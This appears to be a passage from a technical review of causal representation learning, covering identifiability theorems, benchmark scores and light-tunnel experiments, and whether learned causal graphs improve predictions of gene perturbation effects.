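In one experiment, the training images showed two balls at different heights, but never both in the upper half. The additive model could generate images with both balls high, while an ordinary decoder could not. On images with both balls high, the additive model's learned variables also matched the true heights better, scoring 89.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary decoder.

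Many images are not sums of separate contributions. The contributions don't add up when one ball hides part of another, so Lachapelle and colleagues excluded such images from their experiments. In the light tunnel, the polarisers multiply the brightness of the lights by a factor. Taking logarithms can turn a product into a sum, and the theory allows this when the transformation is known, but it would not help where the image is overexposed.

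An additive decoder also solves only part of the prediction problem. It can draw the balls at any pair of heights we choose. But if the first ball's height affects the second's and someone moves only the first, we still have to work out where the second will go. The decoder is enough on its own only when the intervention sets every hidden variable.

| Source | What it can predict | Structure assumed in place of a graph |
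|---|---|---|
| Saengkyongam and colleagues | The average outcome of an untried action value | Actions shift the hidden variables linearly, and the noise covers every value |
| von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues | Weighted sums of tested perturbations | Shifts add up in a Gaussian latent space |
| Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues | Untried combinations of tested interventions | A known grouping of the interventions into factors |
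| Yi and colleagues | Attributes whose descriptions combine observed ones | Log densities change linearly with a known description |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Images of untried combinations of latent values | Each block makes a separate contribution to the image |

### Agents that adapt to every shift

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind use a theorem to argue that any agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. This seems to imply that predicting new interventions requires a graph. They present the result as a justification for CRL.

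Their agent makes one decision and receives a reward that depends on that decision and on some environment variables. They assume that each variable has finitely many values and that the variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all. The decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the reward, which is true of classification but not of steering a robot. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.

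The changes are "local" interventions, which replace a variable's value v with some f(v) that depends on no other variable. Examples include holding a variable constant and adding a fixed amount to it. The agent knows which change has occurred and must choose the best decision under every local intervention on every variable, and under every random mixture of these interventions. By Theorem 1, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the reward, for all environments except a set of measure zero.

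The proof works out probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a machine fails with an unknown probability p, and the agent bets on whether it will fail. We tell the agent that someone will force a failure with probability q and otherwise leave the machine alone. The total probability of failure is then q + (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent starts to bet on failure when this passes 1/2. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. We can repeat the test while holding the temperature high, then while holding it low. If the agent switches at different values of q, the temperature affects whether the machine fails.

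Real agents make mistakes, so Theorem 2 requires only that the agent's expected reward stay within some margin of the best possible. The agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model, which may lack some weak arrows. For small margins, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the margin. Theorem 3 gives the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions under all such changes.

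These theorems are consistent with the graph-free results, which cover far fewer interventions. An agent that meets Richens and Everitt's condition can predict the effect of setting Z₂ to 0, a case where the additive-shift model fails. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle only a smaller set of changes to have learned only part of the causal model. Similarly, *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge.

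The theorems also assume that the changes and the reward refer to the true variables. If we tell an agent that Z₁ has gone up by 1 and it raises its prediction of Z₂ by 1, we can infer the arrow between them. In the additive-shift model, the labels identify only which perturbation the experimenter applied, and the predictions are about images. The true model with Z₁ → Z₂ and the rival with two independent noises predict the same images for every combination of shifts, so we could not learn which graph is correct even from a perfect predictor of those images.

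"Learned a causal model" also has a limited meaning here. Richens and Everitt prove that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. They don't show that the agent stores a graph, or that its designers must use a graph-learning algorithm.

The theorems limit what any training method can achieve. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that predicts a label from features the label causes. The classifier has to adapt to interventions on both the label and the features, but it is trained only on pairs of features and labels collected without interventions. If it succeeded, we could infer the causal direction from its decisions, but such data can't determine that direction without further assumptions. No architecture or training method can therefore guarantee success from these data alone.

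## What happens when the methods are run on systems with known answers?

The theorems so far assume unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the best fit. To test CRL methods without these advantages, researchers run them on systems whose causal variables and graph they know, and compare the output with the truth. They usually score the variables and the graph separately, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

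### Scoring the variables and the graph

The most common score for how well a method recovers the variables is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, computes it by correlating every true variable with every learned coordinate, ignoring signs, and matching them one to one to make the total correlation as large as possible. The MCC is the average correlation of the matched pairs, so a perfect score is 1. If a method returns more coordinates than there are variables, *CausalVerse* counts only the best matches.

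Ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so the MCC can understate success. If a method learns the cube of a standard Gaussian variable, it has identified the variable element-wise, but the correlation is only about 0.77. *Learning General Causal Structures with Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis* (2025) instead uses Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 for any increasing function. For blocks of variables, evaluators use the R² for predicting the true variables from the learned block. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) explains the disentanglement score, which measures whether each learned coordinate captures at most one true variable.

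The usual measure for graphs is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts the wrong arrows. The learned variables come in no particular order, so the evaluator has to match them to the true ones before comparing arrows. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) uses the matching that gives the highest MCC. If the learned variables are badly wrong, this matching is close to arbitrary, and so is the SHD.

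A high MCC does not guarantee a good graph. Let V₁ be a standard Gaussian variable and V₂ := 0.5V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is independent standard Gaussian noise. Suppose a method returns V₁ and U₂, as in the spurious ICA solution. The correlation between U₂ and V₂ is 0.89, so the MCC is about 0.95. But V₁ and U₂ are independent, so the learned graph misses the only arrow. Weaker arrows make the MCC higher, because each noise term then accounts for more of its variable's variance.

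Published results that report both scores include the following. "Slopes" means the slopes of the log density, which the method of Varıcı and colleagues requires as input.

| Test | Variables | Wrong arrows (SHD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamella and colleagues, simulated photographs | MCC 0.891 | 2.0 |
| Gamella and colleagues, real photographs | MCC 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Varıcı and colleagues, 5 variables, exact slopes | Relative error 0.03 | 0.12 |
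| Varıcı and colleagues, 8 variables, exact slopes | Relative error 0.16 | 1.56 |
| Varıcı and colleagues, 5 variables, estimated slopes | Relative error 1.19 | 5.1 |
| Varıcı and colleagues, 8 variables, estimated slopes | Relative error 0.81 | 11.9 |
| Brehmer and colleagues, 3D scenes, implicit causal model | Disentanglement 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Brehmer and colleagues, 3D scenes, model assuming independence | Disentanglement 0.82 | 1.67 |

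In the last row, the variables are fairly good but the graph is clearly poor, since scenes with three variables can have at most three arrows.

Varıcı and colleagues simulated 100 random graphs for each setting. Their encoder already had the right functional form, and the runs with exact slopes used information that a real analyst would not have. Even with exact slopes, the recovered graphs with eight variables had about 1.5 wrong arrows, compared with an average of 14 true ones. When the slopes had to be estimated from data, both scores were much worse. Guessing zero for every variable would give a relative error of 1. The graphs with five variables have five arrows on average, so returning no arrows would have produced about five errors, compared with the method's 5.1.

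### The light tunnel

Researchers mostly test their CRL methods on synthetic data that follow the methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues used the light tunnel to test such methods on images from a real camera. The tunnel's other sensors measure the light intensity at several positions, the current drawn by the light source, and the angles of the polarisers.

The researchers tested three methods, each from five random starting points. They set the lights and polarisers to satisfy each method's assumptions about the latent variables, so only the mixing function could violate the method's assumptions. They then repeated the tests on a noise-free simulator in which a small neural network generated the images.

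The first method, contrastive CRL, assumes linear causal equations with Gaussian noise and a noise-free mixing function. It learns from one undisturbed dataset and an intervention on each variable. On the simulated photographs it recovered the variables reasonably well, but its graph had two wrong arrows in every run. On the real photographs it recovered neither the variables nor the graph. Its graphs averaged 7.6 wrong arrows, although five variables form only ten pairs, and they differed greatly across the five starting points.

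Gamella and colleagues attribute this drop to noise. The LEDs switch on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in a complicated way, and the sensors add noise of their own. The strength of this noise depends on the polariser angles, so it isn't simply added to a clean image. Noise may cause the drop because the method has to detect each intervention in the latent space, which is hard with noisy images.

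The second method, a multiview method, looks for what different sensors have in common, as in the greenhouse example. It recovered the three light settings as a block from the photographs and the light sensors, even though different light settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the theory. It failed to recover either polariser angle from the photographs and the angle sensors, although the angle sensors measure the angles almost directly. The networks for the angle sensors learned the angles, but the network for the photographs did not, even though a network of the same design could learn them when trained with labels.

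The third method, CITRIS, uses time series and needs to know which variable each intervention targeted. Ideally, each learned coordinate would predict its own variable with an R² near 1 and the others with an R² near 0. On the real data, the average R² for the right variable was 0.09, and the largest for a wrong one was 0.62. The simulator gave almost the same result (0.12 and 0.64), so camera noise can't be the main cause of the poor results.

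Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether the assumptions or the training was at fault when the multiview method and CITRIS failed. They searched over many training settings, reproduced experiments from the original papers and consulted the methods' inventors. They also found that details such as preprocessing and network design drastically affected some of the results, which makes a failure hard to trace.

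These failures show that an identification theorem is weak evidence that a method will work with a real camera. They don't contradict the theorems, which don't cover whether training will succeed. The test can't show whether a method's assumptions about causal mechanisms hold in nature, because the operators programmed the causal relations among the settings. Passing it wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere either.

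### Fitting the wrong graph

In some models, a mistake about the graph also makes the model recover the variables badly. This happened in the two-variable experiment mentioned earlier, in which von Kügelgen and colleagues fitted a separate normalizing flow for each choice of graph and intervention targets. They simulated 50 systems with the graph V₁ → V₂, linear Gaussian mechanisms and a nonlinear mixing function. Each system had one dataset with no intervention and, for each variable, one dataset with a perfect intervention on it.

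The MCC was close to 1 only when both choices were correct. The correct model also tended to fit new data best, so an analyst who didn't know the truth could usually have identified that model by comparing how well each one fit new data.

The two problems are coupled here because the graph restricts which coordinates the flow can use. If the graph has no arrow, the coordinates must be independent in every dataset. The perfect intervention on V₂ makes this impossible, as it did for the three dials, so training can only find a compromise.

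Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that reliably identifying the variables requires recovering the correct graph and targets. This is plausible for models that build in a graph and learn from interventions, but not for CRL in general, since the greenhouse sensors identify their variables without a graph. Even for models that build one in, the exact graph may not be necessary. In a follow-up with three variables and nonlinear mechanisms, von Kügelgen and colleagues supplied only the causal order and used one intervention per variable, fewer than their theorem requires. The models that fitted the data best still generally had the correct targets, and they approximately recovered the variables.

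### Learning without an explicit graph

Brehmer and colleagues avoid searching for a graph by using the model described earlier, which they call an implicit latent causal model. It learns from before-and-after photographs and contains the graph only implicitly.

Suppose the light tunnel's red dial is at 100, its green dial follows G := 0.5R + U₂ with U₂ = 20, and its polariser angle dial follows θ₁ := 0.2G + U₃ with U₃ = 10. Green is then at 70 and the angle is 24 degrees. If someone sets green to 150, the angle rises to 40 degrees.

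The model encodes each photograph as a list of noises. For the second photograph, it computes the noises that would have produced the new settings under the old equations. Green's noise has to be 100, because 0.5 × 100 + 100 = 150. The angle's noise is still 10, because 0.2 × 150 + 10 = 40. Two settings changed, but only green's noise did, so the model can identify green as the target of the intervention.

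It then learns a function that turns the noises back into each causal variable. The new setting of green was chosen at random, regardless of red, so it is independent of all the old noises. But green's new noise is the new setting minus 0.5R, which depends on red. To remove this dependence, the function for green has to add 0.5R back, so it encodes the arrow from red to green. To extract the graph, Brehmer and colleagues tried ENCO, an existing graph-learning method, and a heuristic of their own that checks which inputs each function depends on.

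The tests used a system with two variables, rendered 3D scenes with six different causal graphs, and images of a simulated robot arm that presses buttons on a circuit of lights. The model's disentanglement scores were 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97, and the graphs from ENCO had no wrong arrows. The graphs from the heuristic also had none, except on the 3D scenes, where they averaged 0.17 wrong arrows.

A comparison model that assumed the variables were independent had disentanglement scores of 0.35, 0.82 and 0.34, and averaged 1.00, 1.67 and 5.00 wrong arrows. But it was just as accurate at identifying which variable each intervention targeted, with 96% to 100% correct. The noises alone are enough for that task, so a model can recognise an intervention without having learned the variables or how they affect one another.

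The simulations behind these results mostly satisfy the theory's assumptions, including the demanding requirement of before-and-after pairs with unchanged noise. When the robot's lights could only be on or off, the model had difficulty separating the variables. In further tests with linear causal equations, it was reliable up to about ten variables, but beyond that it recovered both the variables and the graph less accurately.

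### How small errors in the variables change the graph

Many methods find the variables first and then learn the graph from them, so errors in the first step carry over to the second. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of three variables. The first and third are independent given the second, but this doesn't hold for noisy measurements of the three.

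For example, let V₁ be a standard Gaussian variable, V₂ := V₁ + N₂ and V₃ := V₂ + N₃, where both noises are independent standard Gaussians. A graph-learning method should leave out the arrow from V₁ to V₃ because their partial correlation given V₂, the correlation that remains after we account for V₂, is zero. The table shows what happens if one learned coordinate is slightly wrong.

| Learned coordinates | MCC | Partial correlation of the first and third, given the second |
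|---|---|---|
| V₁, V₂, V₃ | 1 | 0 |
| V₁, V₂ plus independent noise of variance 0.5, V₃ | 0.965 | 0.22 |
| V₁, V₂, V₃ + 0.2V₁ | 0.999 | 0.14 |

With 10,000 photographs, an ordinary test would easily detect either partial correlation, which would add a false arrow to the graph. The representation in the last row gives the wrong graph even though its MCC is almost perfect. The test by Yao, Huang and colleagues described earlier would detect this error, because the third coordinate still depends on V₁ once V₂ and V₃ are known.

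Leftover mixing can also hide a true arrow. If V₃ := V₂ + 0.2V₁ + N₃ and the learned third coordinate is V₃ − 0.2V₁, the direct effect of V₁ disappears, although the MCC is again 0.999.

More data can make the graph worse if the variables don't also become more accurate. Suppose the second coordinate has a correlation of 0.99 with V₂, and the other two are exact. The partial correlation between those two, given the second, is about 0.027. A test on 1,000 photographs would usually miss it and return the correct chain, while a test on 10,000 would usually detect it and add the false arrow.

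The two kinds of error affect predictions of interventions differently because a decoder can undo exact mixing, as it did in an earlier section, but can't remove noise. Suppose the second coordinate contains noise of variance 0.5, as in the table, and someone sets V₂ to 2. V₃ should then average 2. A model with the correct chain predicts 1.6, because noise in a cause makes its effect look weaker. A model with an extra arrow from V₁ to V₃ fits the noisy data better but predicts only 1.33, because it attributes part of V₂'s effect to V₁. Extra arrows that respect the causal order are harmless when the variables are exact but can be harmful when they are noisy.

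### How much data do the variables and the graph need?

Lee and colleagues provide finite-sample guarantees for the linear setting described earlier, where each intervention holds a group of variables constant. Those variables add no variation to that dataset, so the procedure first compares datasets to identify them. For each variable, the datasets in which it was free share one direction of variation in the measurements, which shows how the variable affects them. The procedure then inverts the estimated mixing to recover the variables and uses the two noise levels in the undisturbed data to find the graph.

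Suppose there are n observations in total, p measurements and d latent variables, and at most r variables are free in any intervened dataset. Under regularity conditions, the typical error in each variable's column of the mixing matrix is at most a constant times

√(r log(pn) / n).

The procedure recovers the graph exactly if the weakest arrow is stronger than a constant times

√(d² log(pn) / n).

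Both results hold with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn). If we ignore the logarithms, we need four times as much data to guarantee the correct graph when the weakest arrow is half as strong, or when there are twice as many variables. The guarantee for the mixing matrix does not depend on the strength of the arrows, so a dataset can be large enough to guarantee accurate variables but too small to guarantee the correct graph.

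These are upper bounds on the error, so the procedure may do better in practice. Lee and colleagues know of only one earlier error bound for CRL. It is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for theirs. However, their model leaves out measurement noise, which caused contrastive CRL to fail in the light tunnel.

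Wu and colleagues allow for measurement noise, but they assume that the graph and the intervention targets are known. Their method uses empirical Bayes, which corrects each noisy reading using the distribution of all the readings. For example, suppose a latent variable is standard Gaussian and the measurement noise has variance 1. A reading of 2 is probably too high, because readings of 2 are more often caused by positive noise than by a latent value of 2 or more, and the best estimate is 1. The method calculates these corrections from the slope of the log density of the readings. For each variable, it estimates this slope using the variable's own reading, its parents' readings and whether an intervention targeted it.

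In 40 simulations of a chain of four variables with 100 measurements each, the method recovered the variables most accurately when it had either the true graph or a fully connected graph in the correct causal order. Its results were less stable with an empty graph and worse when it ignored the intervention labels, but every version with the correction did better than the methods without it.

The graph mattered less in a test based on real measurements of 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells. Wu and colleagues treated the protein levels as the latent variables and simulated 100 noisy mixtures of them. All versions of their method had roughly half the error of the uncorrected ones, including the versions with an empty graph or without intervention labels. The interventions covered only six of the proteins, and the published graph simplifies a system with feedback, so the causal information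 may have been too poor to help.

### Recovering a robot's pose

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) aim to identify blocks of variables instead of individual ones, so that they can use less precise interventions. Their theorem identifies the block of variables that the interventions together target. The interventions can be imperfect and can affect several variables at once, but their effects must be varied enough, and the block must include all the parents of its members. In the light tunnel, red is a parent of green, so interventions on red and green would qualify, but interventions on green alone would not. This theorem identifies the variables that change between datasets, whereas the invariance theorem of Yao, Rancati and colleagues identifies those that stay fixed.

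Acartürk and colleagues tested the CRL method on images of a simulated robot arm with six joints, seen from two cameras. In the first experiment, the data satisfied the usual strong assumptions, including a pair of perfect interventions on each joint, so the aim was to recover each joint angle separately. The typical error ranged from about 7 degrees for the second joint to about 27 degrees for the third. These errors were roughly comparable to those of RoboPEPP, a supervised method, when it was trained on about 6,500 labelled poses, although RoboPEPP was clearly better on some joints. When RoboPEPP was trained on all the available labels, its errors fell to between 2 and 6 degrees. The CRL method used no labels in training, but the researchers used 1,000 separate samples to set the scale of each angle before measuring the errors.

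The second experiment used videos of the arm moving towards different goals. These videos violate even the weaker assumptions of the theorem, because successive frames depend on each other and moving one joint also moves others slightly. The analyst didn't need to know the total number of latent variables. With 32 learned coordinates and ordinary training, the designated block predicted the true joint angles with an R² of 0.23. Adding a penalty based on the theorem raised this to 0.61. The R² for all 32 coordinates fell from 0.77 to 0.67, so the penalty lost some information about the joints but put most of what remained in the designated block. Acartürk and colleagues did not score a causal graph in either experiment.

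### Did any of the tests include unseen interventions?

None of these experiments measures how accurately a learned model predicts an unseen intervention. Most score only the recovered variables, the mixing function or the graph. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did evaluate their models on new data, but they used it to choose between candidate graphs and intervention targets, and they had already fitted the models to the same kinds of intervention.

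Brehmer and colleagues came closest to testing predictions of unseen interventions. In the robot circuit, they changed the learned coordinate for the arm and used their model to compute the effects. The generated images show the arm moving and lights coming on, whereas changing the coordinate without its causal effects moves only the arm. But the training data included interventions on every variable, and the images are examples rather than measurements of prediction error.

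*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) reports both the SHD and the structural intervention distance, which counts the wrong predictions that follow from errors in a graph. But this distance is calculated as if the rest of the model were exact, so it would not detect a decoder that fails on new combinations of settings.

The light tunnel would be a good place to test predictions of unseen interventions directly. Researchers could train a model on photographs in which the operators set red and green separately, use it to predict the photographs that result from setting both together, and then take those photographs to check the predictions.

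## Does causal structure improve predictions of gene perturbations?

Geneticists already have data for the kind of test that the light tunnel still lacks. They activate one gene in some cells and two in others. A model trained only on the cells with one activated gene then has to predict the readings from the cells with two. Nobody knows the true hidden variables or graph in these cells, but researchers can still check the predictions.

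### Cells with one or two activated genes

Much of this research uses data that Norman and colleagues published in 2019. They used CRISPR activation to make chosen genes more active in human leukaemia cells, then sequenced the RNA in each cell to measure how active thousands of its genes were. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count 105,528 cells, 105 perturbations of single genes and 131 of gene pairs. Other researchers report somewhat different numbers because they clean the data differently.

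Since 105 genes form 5,460 possible pairs, biologists would rather predict the effects of perturbing most pairs than test them. An untested pair is a new combination of interventions. Predicting the effect of perturbing a gene for the first time is harder, because the training data contain no examples of that perturbation.

Sequencing destroys the cells, so a model can only compare populations of cells. In a CRL model of these data, the hidden variables stand for cellular programs, which are groups of genes that act together. The decoder turns the state of these programs into readings for individual genes.

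### A model that learns the programs and their graph

Zhang and colleagues built such a model to test their theory of soft interventions. An encoder turns an unperturbed cell's readings into noise variables. Another network assigns each perturbation a single hidden variable to target and the size of the shift to apply to it. Linear structural equations compute the hidden variables from the noise and the shift, and a decoder converts them into the readings of a "virtual" perturbed cell. The model is trained to make virtual cells resemble real cells with the same perturbation. It also learns the arrows between hidden variables, with a penalty that keeps the graph sparse. To predict the effect of a pair of perturbations, the model applies both shifts at once.

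The training data contained 8,907 unperturbed cells and cells from 105 single-gene perturbations, each with readings for 5,000 genes. The model had 105 hidden variables. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 112 two-gene perturbations, none of which it had seen. For each one, they compared the average readings of the virtual cells with those of the real cells. The R² averaged 0.98 over all genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes whose activity changed most. For single-gene perturbations, the figures were 0.99 and 0.95.

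Some of the predictions were clearly wrong. On a two-dimensional map of the data, the virtual cells for the gene pair SET and IRF1 fell in the same region as the real ones, but those for ETS2 and DUSP9 did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the genes in pairs like ETS2 and DUSP9 may interact, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

### Why R² can flatter a model

Some genes are very active in every cell and others are almost silent, regardless of the perturbation. A model can therefore get a high R² over all genes by learning these stable differences, even if it learns nothing about the perturbation's effects.

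For example, suppose that the average readings of 5,000 genes have a variance of 1 across genes, and that a perturbation raises 50 of them by 1. A model that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 50/5,000 = 0.01, which gives an R² of about 0.99. Scoring only the most affected genes helps, as does correlating the predicted *changes* with the observed ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model with parts removed, and these ablations show how little R² can reveal. They also measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole populations of cells, not just their averages. Lower MMD is better.

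| Version of the model | MMD, single genes | MMD, unseen pairs | R², unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.324 | 0.432 | 0.978 |
| Without the causal layer | 0.348 | 0.427 | 0.978 |
| Without the loss that matches populations | 2.966 | 3.358 | 0.972 |

Removing the loss that matches populations makes the MMD for pairs almost eight times as large but lowers R² by only 0.006. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor MMD to mode collapse, where the model generates too little variety.

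### Did the learned graph help?

The version without the causal layer replaces the structural equations and their graph with an ordinary neural network. It did slightly worse on single-gene perturbations but just as well on unseen pairs. Its MMD for pairs was even 0.005 lower, though the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model without the causal structure may better capture pairs whose effects are not additive.

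The graph may also have made so little difference because, in this implementation, the structural equations are linear and every intervention is a shift. A flexible decoder can then represent the effects of the arrows itself, as in the additive-shift model of the earlier section. A correct graph was therefore unlikely to improve predictions in this experiment, although Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for new combinations also covers soft interventions that are not shifts.

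To find a graph that biologists could interpret, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of hidden variables until each one was the target of at least one perturbation. This left seven variables and divided the 105 genes into seven groups. They trained this smaller model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. Its arrows from DUSP9 to MAPK1 and ETS2 agree with the findings of Norman and colleagues.

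This agreement is encouraging but limited. MAPK1 and ETS2 belong to the same group, so the two confirmed links are a single arrow in the learned graph. The R² values for pairs come from the 105-variable model, so they don't test the seven-group graph. DUSP9 and ETS2 are also the pair the larger model predicted badly, so finding a link between two genes may not be enough to predict their combined effect.

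A small simulation gives some evidence that causal knowledge can improve predictions. Zhang and colleagues generated data from a graph with five variables and gave the model the target of each intervention. With the correct targets, the MMD for unseen pairs of interventions was 0.041, and the learned graph had two wrong arrows. When they swapped two of the targets, the MMD rose to 0.181 and the number of wrong arrows rose to six. The MMD for single interventions hardly changed. Because the targets and the graph got worse together, we can't tell from the simulation which of them mattered for the predictions.

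### Adding up the separate effects

The simplest way to predict a pair is to add the two separate effects to the unperturbed average:

μ_AB = μ_A + μ_B − μ₀.

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average readings after perturbing each gene alone, and μ₀ is the average for unperturbed cells. This additive model needs no neural network, hidden variables or graph.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared such baselines with deep-learning models in 2025. The models included GEARS, a neural network that uses existing knowledge of how genes are related, and several foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on data from many cells. According to Jiang, Liu and colleagues, the comparison found that these models did not consistently predict average readings better than the additive model on the Norman data.

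Jiang, Liu and colleagues ran their own comparison with PerturbedVAE, a causal model they developed. All three methods in the table learned from single-gene perturbations and predicted the effects of unseen pairs.

| Method | Error in the average readings | Correlation of predicted and observed changes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 2.54 | 0.908 | 0.643 |
| PerturbedVAE | 3.72 | 0.687 | 0.997 |
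| GEARS | 4.68 | 0.463 | 0.973 |

The additive model has the smallest error and the highest correlation, but also the lowest R². Under the usual definition, when methods predict the same averages, the one with the smallest squared error also has the highest R². The R² column is therefore a poor guide to which method predicts best. Error and correlation directly measure how well each method predicts the readings and their changes, and the additive model does much better than the others on both.

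Jiang, Liu and colleagues reply that averages hide the differences between cells, which a causal model is meant to explain. When they compared each prediction with individual cells, PerturbedVAE had an R² of 0.984, while the additive model's was negative. But the additive model again had the smaller error (0.442 compared with 0.449). They describe a negative R² as worse than predicting the true average for each perturbation. By that definition, PerturbedVAE's R² could not be positive, because they represent each method's prediction by a single average, and no single average can have a smaller squared error than the true one. The R² must therefore have been calculated against an easier baseline, so it is weak evidence that PerturbedVAE captures the variation between cells.

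### A nonlinear model and its linear counterpart

von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues tested their additive-shift model on the same cells. Their autoencoder assumes that perturbations add in a hidden space, and it doesn't learn a graph. They compared it with a linear version of itself, in which the encoder and decoder leave the data unchanged and the shifts add directly in the gene readings. The comparison therefore shows what the learned representation contributes.

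The training data included all the single-gene perturbations and a quarter of the pairs. Another quarter of the pairs were used to choose settings, and the remaining half were used for testing. This still tests new combinations, but it is easier than Zhang and colleagues' test because the model is trained on some pairs.

Those pairs are also why the linear version can beat the simple additive model. Suppose four genes each raise a reading by 2 on their own, and two pairs of them each raise it by only 3. For a new pair of these genes, the additive model predicts an increase of 4. A linear regression fitted to the unperturbed average, the four single-gene averages and the two pairs predicts an increase of 3.2 over the observed unperturbed reading. Its prediction is lower because it was fitted to pairs whose joint effects were smaller than the sum of their single-gene effects. Von Kügelgen,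 Ketterer and colleagues therefore recommend the regression as a fairer baseline when some pairs are available for training.

Several recent papers argue that scores should give more weight to the genes that a perturbation changes most, and von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues used two such scores. Their autoencoder did better than three earlier deep-learning methods, including GEARS, but only about as well as its linear counterpart. So scores that favor simple baselines don't fully explain why deep learning performs poorly on these data.

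They found similar trends in a dataset by Wessels and colleagues, which covers 158 pairs of perturbations in immune cells, though the differences between methods were smaller. Every method fell far short of a benchmark that predicts half the cells for each pair from the other half.

Noise may be one reason. In von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues' simulations, the nonlinear model did clearly better than the linear one when noise was low, but the two were about equal at intermediate noise levels. Gene readings from single cells are very noisy, so a nonlinear representation may be correct but too hard to learn from the available data.

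### Separating the background from the response

For Jiang, Liu and colleagues, the obstacle is instead that a typical experiment perturbs only a small fraction of a cell's genes, while many theorems in CRL assume that interventions reach every hidden variable. Most of the variation in the readings comes from background programs that no perturbation affects, so a model can reconstruct the data well while mixing this background into its causal variables or failing to capture the perturbations' effects.

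They found signs of this problem in three foundation models. A simple linear classifier identified a cell's perturbation more accurately from principal components, which are weighted sums of the gene readings, than from the models' representations.

PerturbedVAE divides the hidden variables into a background block and a block that responds to perturbations. The responsive variables follow linear structural equations whose coefficients depend on the perturbation. An alignment term in the training loss requires the background block to look the same in perturbed and unperturbed cells. To predict the effect of perturbing an unseen pair of genes, the model encodes the background of an unperturbed cell and generates the responsive variables from a label that marks both genes.

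In the ablations, alignment modestly reduced the error on unseen pairs, from 0.463 to 0.447. Zhang and colleagues' model had an error of 0.608. SAMS-VAE, an earlier model that adds up the effects of perturbations in a hidden space, had an error of 0.463, the same as PerturbedVAE without alignment. Dividing the hidden variables into 20 responsive and 85 background variables worked better than making half or more of them responsive.

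The ablations are evidence that separating the background improves the representation. But none of them removed the arrows between the responsive variables, so they don't show whether the graph contributes anything.

The theory behind alignment doesn't quite match how Jiang, Liu and colleagues apply it. In the greenhouse, temperature could be isolated because two sensors measured the same air at the same moment. For cells, they pair each perturbed cell with a randomly chosen unperturbed cell, which has a different background. If two independently chosen cells must always have the same encoding, the encoder has to give every cell the same output. In practice the penalty is weak enough to leave information in the background block, but the identification theorem assumes perfect alignment. The theorem also requires, for each responsive variable, a perturbation that cuts it off from its causes,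 whereas Zhang and colleagues treat CRISPR activation as a shift that leaves those causes in place.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues also sorted the 105 genes into six groups and learned a graph of arrows between the groups. They point to several arrows that match known biology, such as one from TGFBR2 to SNAI1. But TGFBR2 is in a group of 35 genes and SNAI1 is in a group of 20, so a known link between any of 700 gene pairs could make an arrow between the two groups look plausible. They acknowledge that these matches are not a comprehensive biological validation.

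### Genes that nobody has perturbed

*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions for genes that were never perturbed in training. Its model, CITE-VAE, extends the use of separate background and responsive blocks to data collected over time. Each responsive variable depends on its parents at the previous time point, so all the arrows point forward in time.

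The data come from human stem cells measured at four time points after researchers knocked out one of 23 genes. Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues left out one gene at a time, trained the model on the other 22 knockouts and on unperturbed cells, and predicted the effect of the missing knockout. A new knockout is not necessarily an intervention on a new hidden variable, because it may act on a program that other knockouts also affect.

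The identification theorem gives conditions for recovering the hidden variables, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for a new knockout. It lets the mechanisms depend on the perturbation in any way, so it assumes no connection between the new knockout and the old ones.

Nearly every method in the comparison had an R² above 0.95, including Elastic Net, a standard form of linear regression. CITE-VAE's clearest advantage was in the correlation between predicted and observed changes (0.691, compared with 0.621 for SAMS-VAE and 0.232 for Zhang and colleagues' model). Elastic Net had no usable score on this measure, but it was about as good as CITE-VAE at picking out the genes that changed most, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.625 compared with 0.617. Its average absolute error was also smaller than CITE-VAE's (0.011 compared with 0.033).

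The ablations come closer to testing the graph than those for PerturbedVAE, because one removed the penalty that keeps the graph sparse. Removing this penalty lowered the correlation between predicted and observed changes from 0.691 to 0.399. Removing alignment instead lowered it to 0.389, and removing both lowered it to 0.385. Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues conclude that the sparsity penalty and alignment work together, since the model loses most of the benefit when either is missing.

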